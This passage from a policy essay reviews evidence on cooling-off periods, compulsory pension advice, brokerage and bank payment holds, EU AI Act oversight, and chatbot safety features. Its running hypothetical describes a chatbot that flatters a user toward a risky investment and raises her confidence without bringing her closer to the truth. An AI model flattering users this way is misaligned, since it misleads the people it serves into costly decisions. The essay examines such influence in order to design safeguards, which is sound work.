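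A waiting period burdens everyone, not just people who change their minds. A 1974 American law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain information about costs and completing the purchase. Some waited much longer, and lenders may have prolonged the delays to undermine the law. According to Sovern, angry home buyers surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA", the law's acronym. Congress later amended the law, and by the time of Sovern's article the final disclosures had to be available only one business day before the purchase.

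### Waiting periods for handguns

Researchers can use gun waiting periods to test whether delay prevents harm, because they can count deaths instead of changes of mind. The theory is that anger and suicidal impulses often pass within days, so a buyer who must wait may no longer want to harm themselves or someone else by the time they get the gun.

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in American states' waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not (a difference-in-differences design), and adjusted for background checks, income, alcohol consumption, age and other factors. Waiting periods, typically of two to seven days, reduced gun homicides by an estimated 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state.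 Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, but this result disappeared when they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend.

Their second test used the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. These states had not chosen the policy, so local trends in violence are less likely to explain why they had it. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not simply use another weapon. But the Act introduced background checks in many states at the same time, and separating the effect of the wait from that of the checks depends on the statistical model.

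Later work has cast doubt on the homicide result. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated the effects of several kinds of gun law together, using deaths up to 2019. Five years after a state introduced a waiting period, gun homicides were an estimated 1% lower and gun suicides 2% lower than they would otherwise have been. Both estimates are very uncertain, though the range for homicides, from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, excludes a 17% fall. The researchers also assumed that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

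Other studies find an effect on suicide more often than on homicide. UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* describes research by Edwards and colleagues in which delays reduced suicides but not homicides. A review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicide as limited.

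The largest recent estimate for suicide is also hard to interpret. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 12%, and that longer waits reduced them more. An earlier draft (Compta and Hadah, 2025) found a smaller overall reduction that could have been due to chance.

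When states abolished their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Abolishing a delay for gun buyers should not affect other suicides more than gun suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states. Some estimates for particular groups also look too large. A fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population, is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.92 overall.

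ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports that Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a smaller effect, with reductions of about 5% in gun suicides and 2% in all suicides. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. This supports the idea that the delay itself matters, because a waiting period should have less effect on people who can drive to another state and buy a gun the same day.

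Gun waiting periods probably prevent some suicides, perhaps around one gun suicide in 20, but their effect on homicide remains disputed. The evidence that they help is stronger than for any right to cancel, but researchers have tested the two kinds of law differently. Nearly every gun buyer presumably collects the gun when the wait ends, so if researchers had counted only the buyers who changed their minds, waiting periods might have looked as useless as the three-day right to cancel. Similarly, a right to cancel that only 1% of customers use might be worthwhile if that 1% would otherwise have lost their homes.

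### Delays in bargaining, divorce and abortion

Laboratory experiments show more directly how quickly anger can fade. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer means giving up money to punish unfairness. Grimm and Mengel found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered without a delay, but 60% to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

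Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tested a 24-hour delay in a large online experiment. The delay reduced rejections when people were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. A longer delay is therefore not always more effective, and its effect may depend on what is at stake.

In these experiments, delay made some people more willing to accept a bad deal, which also complicates the idea that delay makes people more cautious. Accepting is an improvement if they only wanted money, but not necessarily if they had good reason to refuse unfair treatment. Someone who waits before answering an employer's insulting offer may calm down and accept a salary they should have rejected.

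Waiting periods for divorce and abortion rely on a similar idea, but the delay can do much more harm. A woman who still wants an abortion after the wait may need a later and more expensive procedure, or may have passed the legal limit. If the law requires a clinic visit before the wait begins, she may also have to travel and take time off work twice. A person divorcing a violent spouse stays legally married to them during the wait.

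A drop in divorces or abortions after a state introduces a waiting period is hard to interpret, because some people may have reconsidered while others may have run out of time or money. A useful study would ask people at the start how certain they were, then find out what they did and why. It would also need to follow those who went ahead, since the wait delays them even if few others change their minds.

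### Haste, paternalism and autonomy

The main argument for cooling-off laws is that they greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to everyone else. Camerer and colleagues called this asymmetric paternalism. Consumer Affairs Victoria quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which the only harm to people who don't act impulsively is an unnecessary three-day wait.

Rights to cancel do seem to cost little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said they had spent nothing or very little on the right. But this is partly because so few buyers used it, so a more effective right might cost more. The harm a waiting period does depends on what people are waiting for. Three days without a new car is a small loss, but if a wait made Colin lose his lease, Ruth would lose the whole investment.

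The main objection is that adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including quick ones. Even the British committee whose 1962 report led to one of the first rights to cancel shared this concern. It described the idea that responsible adults should not be free to make a binding bargain on the spot as "novel and not inherently attractive". Some critics add that people will learn less from their mistakes if the law lets them undo every bad purchase. This argument is more convincing for magazine subscriptions than for decisions people make once in a lifetime.

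Supporters can reply that the law only helps people do what they want on reflection, but the calmer choice may not always be what a person really wants. Someone may find the courage to leave a miserable job on Monday and lose that courage by Thursday. A waiting period favours Thursday's preference, and a legislature has no general way to know which preference the person would endorse years later.

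A right to cancel gives people an extra option, while a waiting period takes away the option of acting today. Waiting periods are therefore harder to justify to someone who values autonomy, although there is more evidence that they prevent harm.

Letting people waive the wait can defeat its purpose. At some used-car dealers in Victoria, 30% to 40% of buyers gave up their right to cancel. Dealers usually didn't mention the waiver until the buyer came to collect the car, when most people just wanted to drive it home. House buyers could waive the right only after taking legal advice, which protects them better but costs more. A wait that people choose in advance, such as through an instruction to a bank, avoids most of the objection to imposed waits because it enforces their own earlier decision.

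The usual justification for cooling-off laws also only partly applies to Ruth's case. She has thought about the restaurant for three weeks, longer than most of these laws require. If her judgement is distorted, the cause is probably one-sided evidence rather than haste. The argument for making her wait would have to be that she will learn something new in the meantime.

### Waiting with the chatbot still available

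No study appears to have tested a waiting period for AI-advised decisions, but the findings on guns and bargaining suggest that a delay should help most when a strong but temporary feeling drives the decision. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a furious message to a former partner may need a delay of only an hour, which would replace the time they would once have spent writing the message themselves.

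A belief built up over weeks is different, because roughly half of an AI's persuasive influence might remain after a fortnight. Even that estimate comes from people who had stopped talking to the AI, whereas Ruth could spend the fortnight asking her chatbot about menus, staffing and what to tell her husband. As in Batista and Griffiths' number game, more conversation could raise her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth, so she might be more certain at the end of the wait than at the start.

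Introduction agencies that ring clients who try to cancel are a partial parallel from consumer law. Harrison's proposal would forbid sellers to contact buyers during the wait, but Ruth would start the conversation with the chatbot herself. Her bank would not know and could not stop her. The chatbot's provider could make it respond differently while she waits, for example by giving her the strongest case against the investment whenever she raises it. The provider would have to know about the wait, though, and might annoy a customer it would prefer to please.

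A more practical approach is to require something to happen during the wait. The housebuilders' customers had a price and a soil report by the end of their 12 to 15 weeks. Ruth could use two weeks to get the accounts of Colin's last business, have a solicitor read the lease and tell her husband about the plan. Each would give her information that the chatbot had not selected. Without such tasks, she may simply wait out the two weeks.

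The default also matters. If the transfer goes ahead automatically after two weeks, Ruth has to make an awkward phone call to stop it. If it needs her confirmation, she can let it lapse without a confrontation, although Colin will still want to know what happened. A chatbot could make cancelling easier by writing the letter or reminding her of the deadline. That would help people who find cancelling too much trouble, but not those who no longer see any reason to cancel.

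## Review requirements already in force in finance, government and chatbots

Some rules similar to those Ruth would face are already in force, and regulators have figures on hundreds of thousands of decisions made under them. The figures rarely include a comparison group, so they show how a requirement can go wrong more clearly than how much harm it prevents.

### Compulsory pension advice in Britain

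A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, usually based on salary and years of service. A defined-contribution pension is a pot of investments that may grow, shrink or run out. In 2015 Britain gave savers more freedom to spend such pots as they liked. This gave people with guaranteed pensions a new reason to swap them for a pot, though the swap is irreversible.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Pension benefits with a guarantee and the advice requirement* (2016) explains the safeguard that came with this freedom. Anyone whose guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000 must take independent advice from an authorised adviser before giving them up. The rule requires outside consultation but does not give the adviser a veto. Royal London's *Safeguarded benefits*, a pension provider's guide, notes that the adviser only confirms in writing that he or she gave advice.

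The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the advisers, told them to assume that a transfer would be wrong for most clients. The FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers* covers 234,951 people who received advice between April 2015 and September 2018. Advisers still told 162,047 of them, or 69%, to transfer. The average pension was worth about £352,000.

The explanation is partly innocent, since people who are happy with their pensions have no reason to see an adviser, and those who do may have unusual circumstances, such as a serious illness. Another 59,086 people dropped out after a first conversation. Advisers recommended a transfer to 55% of people when these dropouts are included.

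The regulator had to read client files to find out whether the advice was suitable. The FCA's *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020) gives results for 377 files from 55 firms. The advice was suitable in 55% and unsuitable in 17%, and the other 28% lacked information that the adviser should have collected. The FCA had picked firms that it thought more likely to give bad advice, so DB transfer advice across the whole market was probably better. But the FCA had found about 90% of advice suitable in the rest of the investment advice market.

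### The British Steel pension scheme

A group of steelworkers had the worst results. In 2017 their employer, Tata Steel UK, was in financial difficulty and separated itself from its pension scheme. Members had until December to choose between a new scheme and a state-backed fund that typically pays somewhat less, and many could also transfer their pensions elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) describes people with little experience of such decisions, a short deadline and an average of £365,000 each to transfer. Many distrusted the company and did not want to leave their savings with it.

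About 95% of the 7,834 members who transferred out had taken advice from a regulated firm. The FCA estimates that 79% of the members who took advice transferred. It reviewed 192 of these cases and found the advice suitable in 21% and unsuitable in 47%.

Among members' claims that Britain's financial compensation scheme had resolved, the average loss was £82,600 and the largest was £489,000. These claims came from people who had complained about firms that could no longer pay, so their losses may not be typical. Because the scheme caps its payments, claimants received £18 million less in total than they had lost.

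The case is troubling for anyone designing a review requirement because the members had done what the law asked of them. Compliance records would have shown that almost everyone consulted a qualified professional before making an irreversible decision. The consultation may even have done harm, because a steelworker with doubts about transferring could reasonably have taken the adviser's recommendation as a sign that transferring was sound.

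### How much the advisers' fees explain

Most of the steelworkers' advisers earned nothing unless the member transferred. The FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers market data October 2018-March 2020* shows that about 80% of recommendations to transfer across the market were made on this basis, called contingent charging. A typical 2% fee on a £350,000 pension would be £7,000, which an adviser would lose by advising the client not to transfer.

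The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned contingent charging for pension transfer advice from October 2020, except in certain limited circumstances. Under the ban, firms had to charge the same whether or not the client transferred. The FCA's *PS20/6 Pension transfer advice* lists the other measures introduced with it.

If the fees had been driving the recommendations, advisers would probably have recommended fewer transfers after the ban. The market figures in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson, 2025) make it possible to check this. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

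| Year to March | People advised | Transfers | Transfers per 100 people advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55 |
| 2021 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62 |
| 2022 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62 |
| 2023 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58 |
| 2024 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43 |

Between the first year and the third, transfers fell by 31% but the number of people advised fell by 39%, so transfers became more common among people who got advice.

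This doesn't show that the ban failed. Firms may have begun to turn away people who were unlikely to benefit from a transfer, leaving a group for whom transferring more often made sense. The later fall is also weak evidence about the ban, because interest rates on government bonds rose sharply and reduced the sums that pension schemes offered. Nobody knows how far the ban improved the advice, since only a review of the advice itself could show that, and the FCA decided that a review would cost too much.

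Two more facts suggest that the initial fee doesn't explain everything. The share of clients whom advisers told to transfer had already fallen from 69% to 57% in the 18 months before April 2020, while most firms still used contingent charging. The regulator's scrutiny alone may have changed some advisers' behaviour. The ban also left another incentive in place, because clients who transfer often keep paying the same firm for ongoing advice, sometimes for decades. About 75% of them agreed to this before the ban was announced and 60% to 66% after it took effect.

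Required advice is not enough when the adviser gains from one answer. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments with conflicted advisers give some reason to think the incentive was a cause, but the pension figures can't separate its effect from the effects of poor training, missing information and clients who already wanted to transfer.

Removing the conflict made advice more expensive for many people who were told not to transfer. Under contingent charging, they often paid nothing, because the clients who transferred covered the cost. After the ban, the average fee for full advice not to transfer rose to a peak of around £4,000. Some people complained that they couldn't find an adviser or resented having to find one. The FCA also allowed a shorter, cheaper form of advice, in which the adviser can only recommend not transferring or say that the answer is unclear without full advice. People who were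 told not to transfer after this shorter advice paid £600 to £900 on average, and many firms charged nothing.

Something similar might work well for Ruth. She could pay an accountant a fixed price to spend an hour looking for reasons to reject the restaurant, and he would recommend a full review only if he found none. He should not earn a commission from Colin when the money arrives.

Few people seem to have ignored advice not to transfer their pensions. In the first period 13% transferred anyway, and in the second 8% did. By comparison, 40% to 50% of patients or doctors in the surgical programmes went ahead after an unfavourable opinion. However, the pension figures cover transfers that the advising firm arranged against its own advice. People could also have gone to another firm, and contingent charging made it cheap to keep asking until an adviser agreed.

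### Trusted contacts and holds at American brokerages

American brokerages use a more selective safeguard, which applies when staff suspect that something is wrong. FINRA, which oversees these firms, describes the safeguard's two parts in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). The first is a trusted contact, whom the customer names in advance and the firm may call if it suspects exploitation or failing health. The contact has no authority over the account. The second is a temporary hold, which stops a payment or trade while the firm investigates.

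A firm may place a hold if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect themselves. The hold lasts 15 to 25 business days at first. If the firm reports the matter to the authorities, it can extend the hold to a total of 55 business days.

In August 2026 FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a shorter delay for suspected fraud against customers of any age. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that this delay could last up to 10 business days, and holds for older or impaired customers up to 145. A trade association objected that customers who had done nothing wrong could face months-long freezes.

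According to FINRA's notice, the firm should use the short delay to reach the customer away from the fraudster's influence, describe the scam it suspects and try to talk the customer out of the payment. This would combine a waiting period with a consultation and give the customer information from a new source.

There is some evidence that the existing powers work. In *Deputization*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2020) estimated the effect of state laws on holds and trusted contacts, using the fact that states introduced them at different times. They found that suspected cases of financial abuse of older people fell by 4% to 6%, and personal bankruptcies by 4.5%. A different draft gives the fall in suspected cases as 0.3 per county per month by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth.

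The second of those figures is 15% of a standard deviation. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* describes it as a 15% cut in abuse, which is a different measure and probably a misreading.

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, counted reports that financial firms sent to the US Treasury. Fewer reports could mean less abuse, but staff who can stop a suspicious payment themselves might feel less need to report it. The second explanation is less likely because financial crimes against older people also fell in separate FBI data. The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated, which is encouraging for a safeguard meant to bring in someone from outside. According to Rice Business, the threat of intervention was often enough to deter abuse, so a sentinel effect may be at work here too.

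None of these sources gives the amount of money holds have saved, and FINRA says it cannot estimate the cost of missed investments and annoyed customers.

A trusted contact can only help investors who have named one, and in a 2024 survey, 42% said they had. Of those who hadn't, 81% did not remember anyone asking them to, and 49% said they would be willing. Firms are supposed to ask when a customer opens an account, so enrolment might rise considerably if they did this better. Customers also need to know what they are agreeing to. NASAA (2026), an association of state and provincial securities regulators, notes that some firms had not explained in writing when they might call the contact.

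### Payment delays at British banks

British banks gained a similar power in October 2024. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked a customer into making a payment, it can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction. Banks previously had to complete such payments by the end of the next business day or refuse them.

No published evaluation appears to show how much these delays have saved. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because in the same month British banks had to start reimbursing most victims of this kind of fraud. That gave banks a strong reason to improve all their checks at the same time. It also gave them a reason to delay doubtful payments even when the customer objected, since a false alarm mostly inconveniences the customer, while the bank now bears much of the loss from any fraud it lets through.

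Ruth's transfer would probably pass through both systems without intervention. Colin is a real friend with a real restaurant, and nothing about the payment suggests fraud. If a bank employee rang to ask whether anyone was pressing her to pay, she could truthfully answer no. Staff can recognise known scams, but they would find it hard to tell whether a sincere customer has a good idea or has been misled by a flattering chatbot.

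### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Governments have also written human review into rules about AI itself. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

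The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching a face on a security camera to a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those areas include many of the situations where a false match could do the most harm.

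Two people who verify a match separately may still not be reviewing it blind, because both may know that the system proposed it. Both will also be looking at the same pair of faces. Face-matching systems tend to confuse people who look alike, and so do human reviewers, so both verifiers could easily approve the same false match. A better test would be to mix the suspect's photograph with several similar faces and ask each verifier to pick out the match, if there is one.

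There is no evidence on how well Article 14 works, because its duties do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They will then cover a bank that uses AI to decide whether Colin is creditworthy, but generally not a chatbot that tells Ruth the restaurant is a wonderful idea.

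### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones and struggle to tell the two apart. The second is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. The agency and the vendor can point to the human in charge, who then takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

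Green argues that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone, but the burden of proof would fall on those proposing human review, almost the reverse of Article 14's approach.

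A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested part of this argument in a real court. When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from a formula that scores risk from the person's age and criminal history.

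It is difficult to measure whether the judge decided correctly, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have committed a crime after a simple release. The researchers used the random assignment to get around this problem. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people in each group would commit no new crime if released. If the judge releases 60 of them without the recommendation and 58 with it, the number who face needless bail rises from 15 to 17. The increase would still be two if the true total were 80, so the researchers can calculate the change in mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there were.

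Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The judge still went against the formula in a quarter or more of cases, but the analysis found no sign that the recommendation helped the judge choose the right cases in which to do so.

On its own, the formula would have demanded bail more often than the judge did from people who would have committed no crime. The language model Llama 3 made the same kind of mistake when given the same information. The judge was clearly better only if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. Below that ratio, the data favoured neither the judge nor the formula.

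The trial partly supports Green. The formula's recommendations influenced an experienced judge without improving the decisions, so an agency shouldn't assume that a human and an algorithm together will outperform the human alone. But the trial also shows that replacing the judge with the formula could have led to more needless bail. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in one county, and the formula is far simpler than a chatbot and isn't designed to persuade.

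Other recent evidence is also mixed. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In Berger and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis, a second person rejected wrong AI answers less than half the time. But the loan evaluators whom Wang and colleagues studied improved on an algorithm when they could see the reasons for its output and had information that it lacked.

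These results are compatible if oversight depends on reviewers having something to check the AI against, as the loan evaluators did. A clerk who sees only a score and an "approve" button cannot tell which scores are wrong, even if he knows about automation bias.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI added a Trusted Contact feature to ChatGPT. Among the features of major chatbots, it comes closest to a safeguard that brings in someone from outside the conversation. OpenAI took the name and much of the design from brokerages.

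A user first chooses to switch the feature on and names someone to contact. Automated systems then check the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of self-harm. If they find any, trained human reviewers assess the case. If the reviewers also think the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice, which does not include the conversation.

The feature does not cover financial decisions or relationships. Ruth could name her sister as her contact, then spend three weeks planning to give Colin most of her savings, and her sister would not be alerted. The feature also does not delay anything or require the user to speak to the contact. It is best seen as an emergency alert, though it shows that a chatbot company can build the systems needed for an external consultation.

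OpenAI appears to have published no figures on how many people have enrolled, how many notices were false alarms, or whether the notices reduced harm. A trial would be difficult because the company could hardly withhold help from people whom reviewers had found to be at risk. It could still randomly vary how it invites users to enrol and compare the groups' outcomes.

Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect acute distress. Anthropic's Claude instead shows the user a banner with helpline details and doesn't alert anyone else. This protects privacy better, but it depends on the person at risk deciding to call.

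### False alarms, privacy and enrolment

Human reviewers matter because serious cases are rare, so most of the people an automated detector flags may be false alarms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985.

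| Stage | People at risk | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After automated detection | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| After human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The second row assumes that reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. Without reviewers, about seven of every eight notices would alarm a friend needlessly, and contacts might soon stop taking the notices seriously. Review makes most notices correct, but it misses another 135 people and requires staff to read more than 11,000 conversations.

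Detecting a distorted decision would be harder. Reviewers can broadly agree on what a suicidal message looks like, but whether Ruth's enthusiasm is a mistake depends on Colin's accounts, which perhaps neither she nor the chatbot has seen. A notice to her sister would also be harder to justify, because most people would forgive a mistaken message about their safety sooner than one about their investments.

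Leaving the conversation out of the notice protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little information. A sister who learns only that something may be wrong has to raise the subject herself, and may not know what to ask. Even a notice without details reveals something about the user. Some users might avoid the subject with the chatbot if they know that strangers could read what they write. Others may have named a partner who later becomes the source of the danger. Making the contact easy to change would help these users, if they think to do it in time.

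An opt-in feature can help only the users who enrol. If one user in ten signs up, and people at risk are no more likely to sign up than anyone else, even a perfect system will miss 90% of cases. The people who most need a contact may also have nobody to name. Voluntary second opinions before surgery were similarly limited because few patients asked for one. But compulsory enrolment would be far more intrusive here than in surgery, because a company would hold the name of a friend or relative for every user and watch for reasons to write to them.

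A chatbot could avoid much of this by making the suggestion to the user instead. When Ruth first mentions the sum, it could ask who else knows about the plan and offer to draft a message to that person. She would control what her sister hears, and a false alarm would take her a few seconds. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than give them an answer, but this does not bring in another person.

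### Laws on breaks and referrals

Several laws now require chatbots to interrupt long conversations or direct people in crisis to human help. Most apply to "companion" chatbots, which people use for something like friendship.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours.

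China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. Users would see a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a staff member would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another person the user had named. This would happen without the user having to call a helpline.

None of these rules covers decisions about money or relationships, and the breaks would do little for Ruth. She talks to her chatbot for an hour or two each evening, so a three-hour timer would never go off. Even if it did, she already knows that the chatbot is not human, and experiments suggest that such labels do not make affirming advice less influential.

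From July 2027, chatbot companies must report to California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those totals will not show whether anyone called, whether the call helped, or how many people the chatbot failed to refer. A company could report more referrals because it got better at detecting distress, because more of its users were in distress, or because it started showing a helpline number to anyone who mentioned feeling sad.
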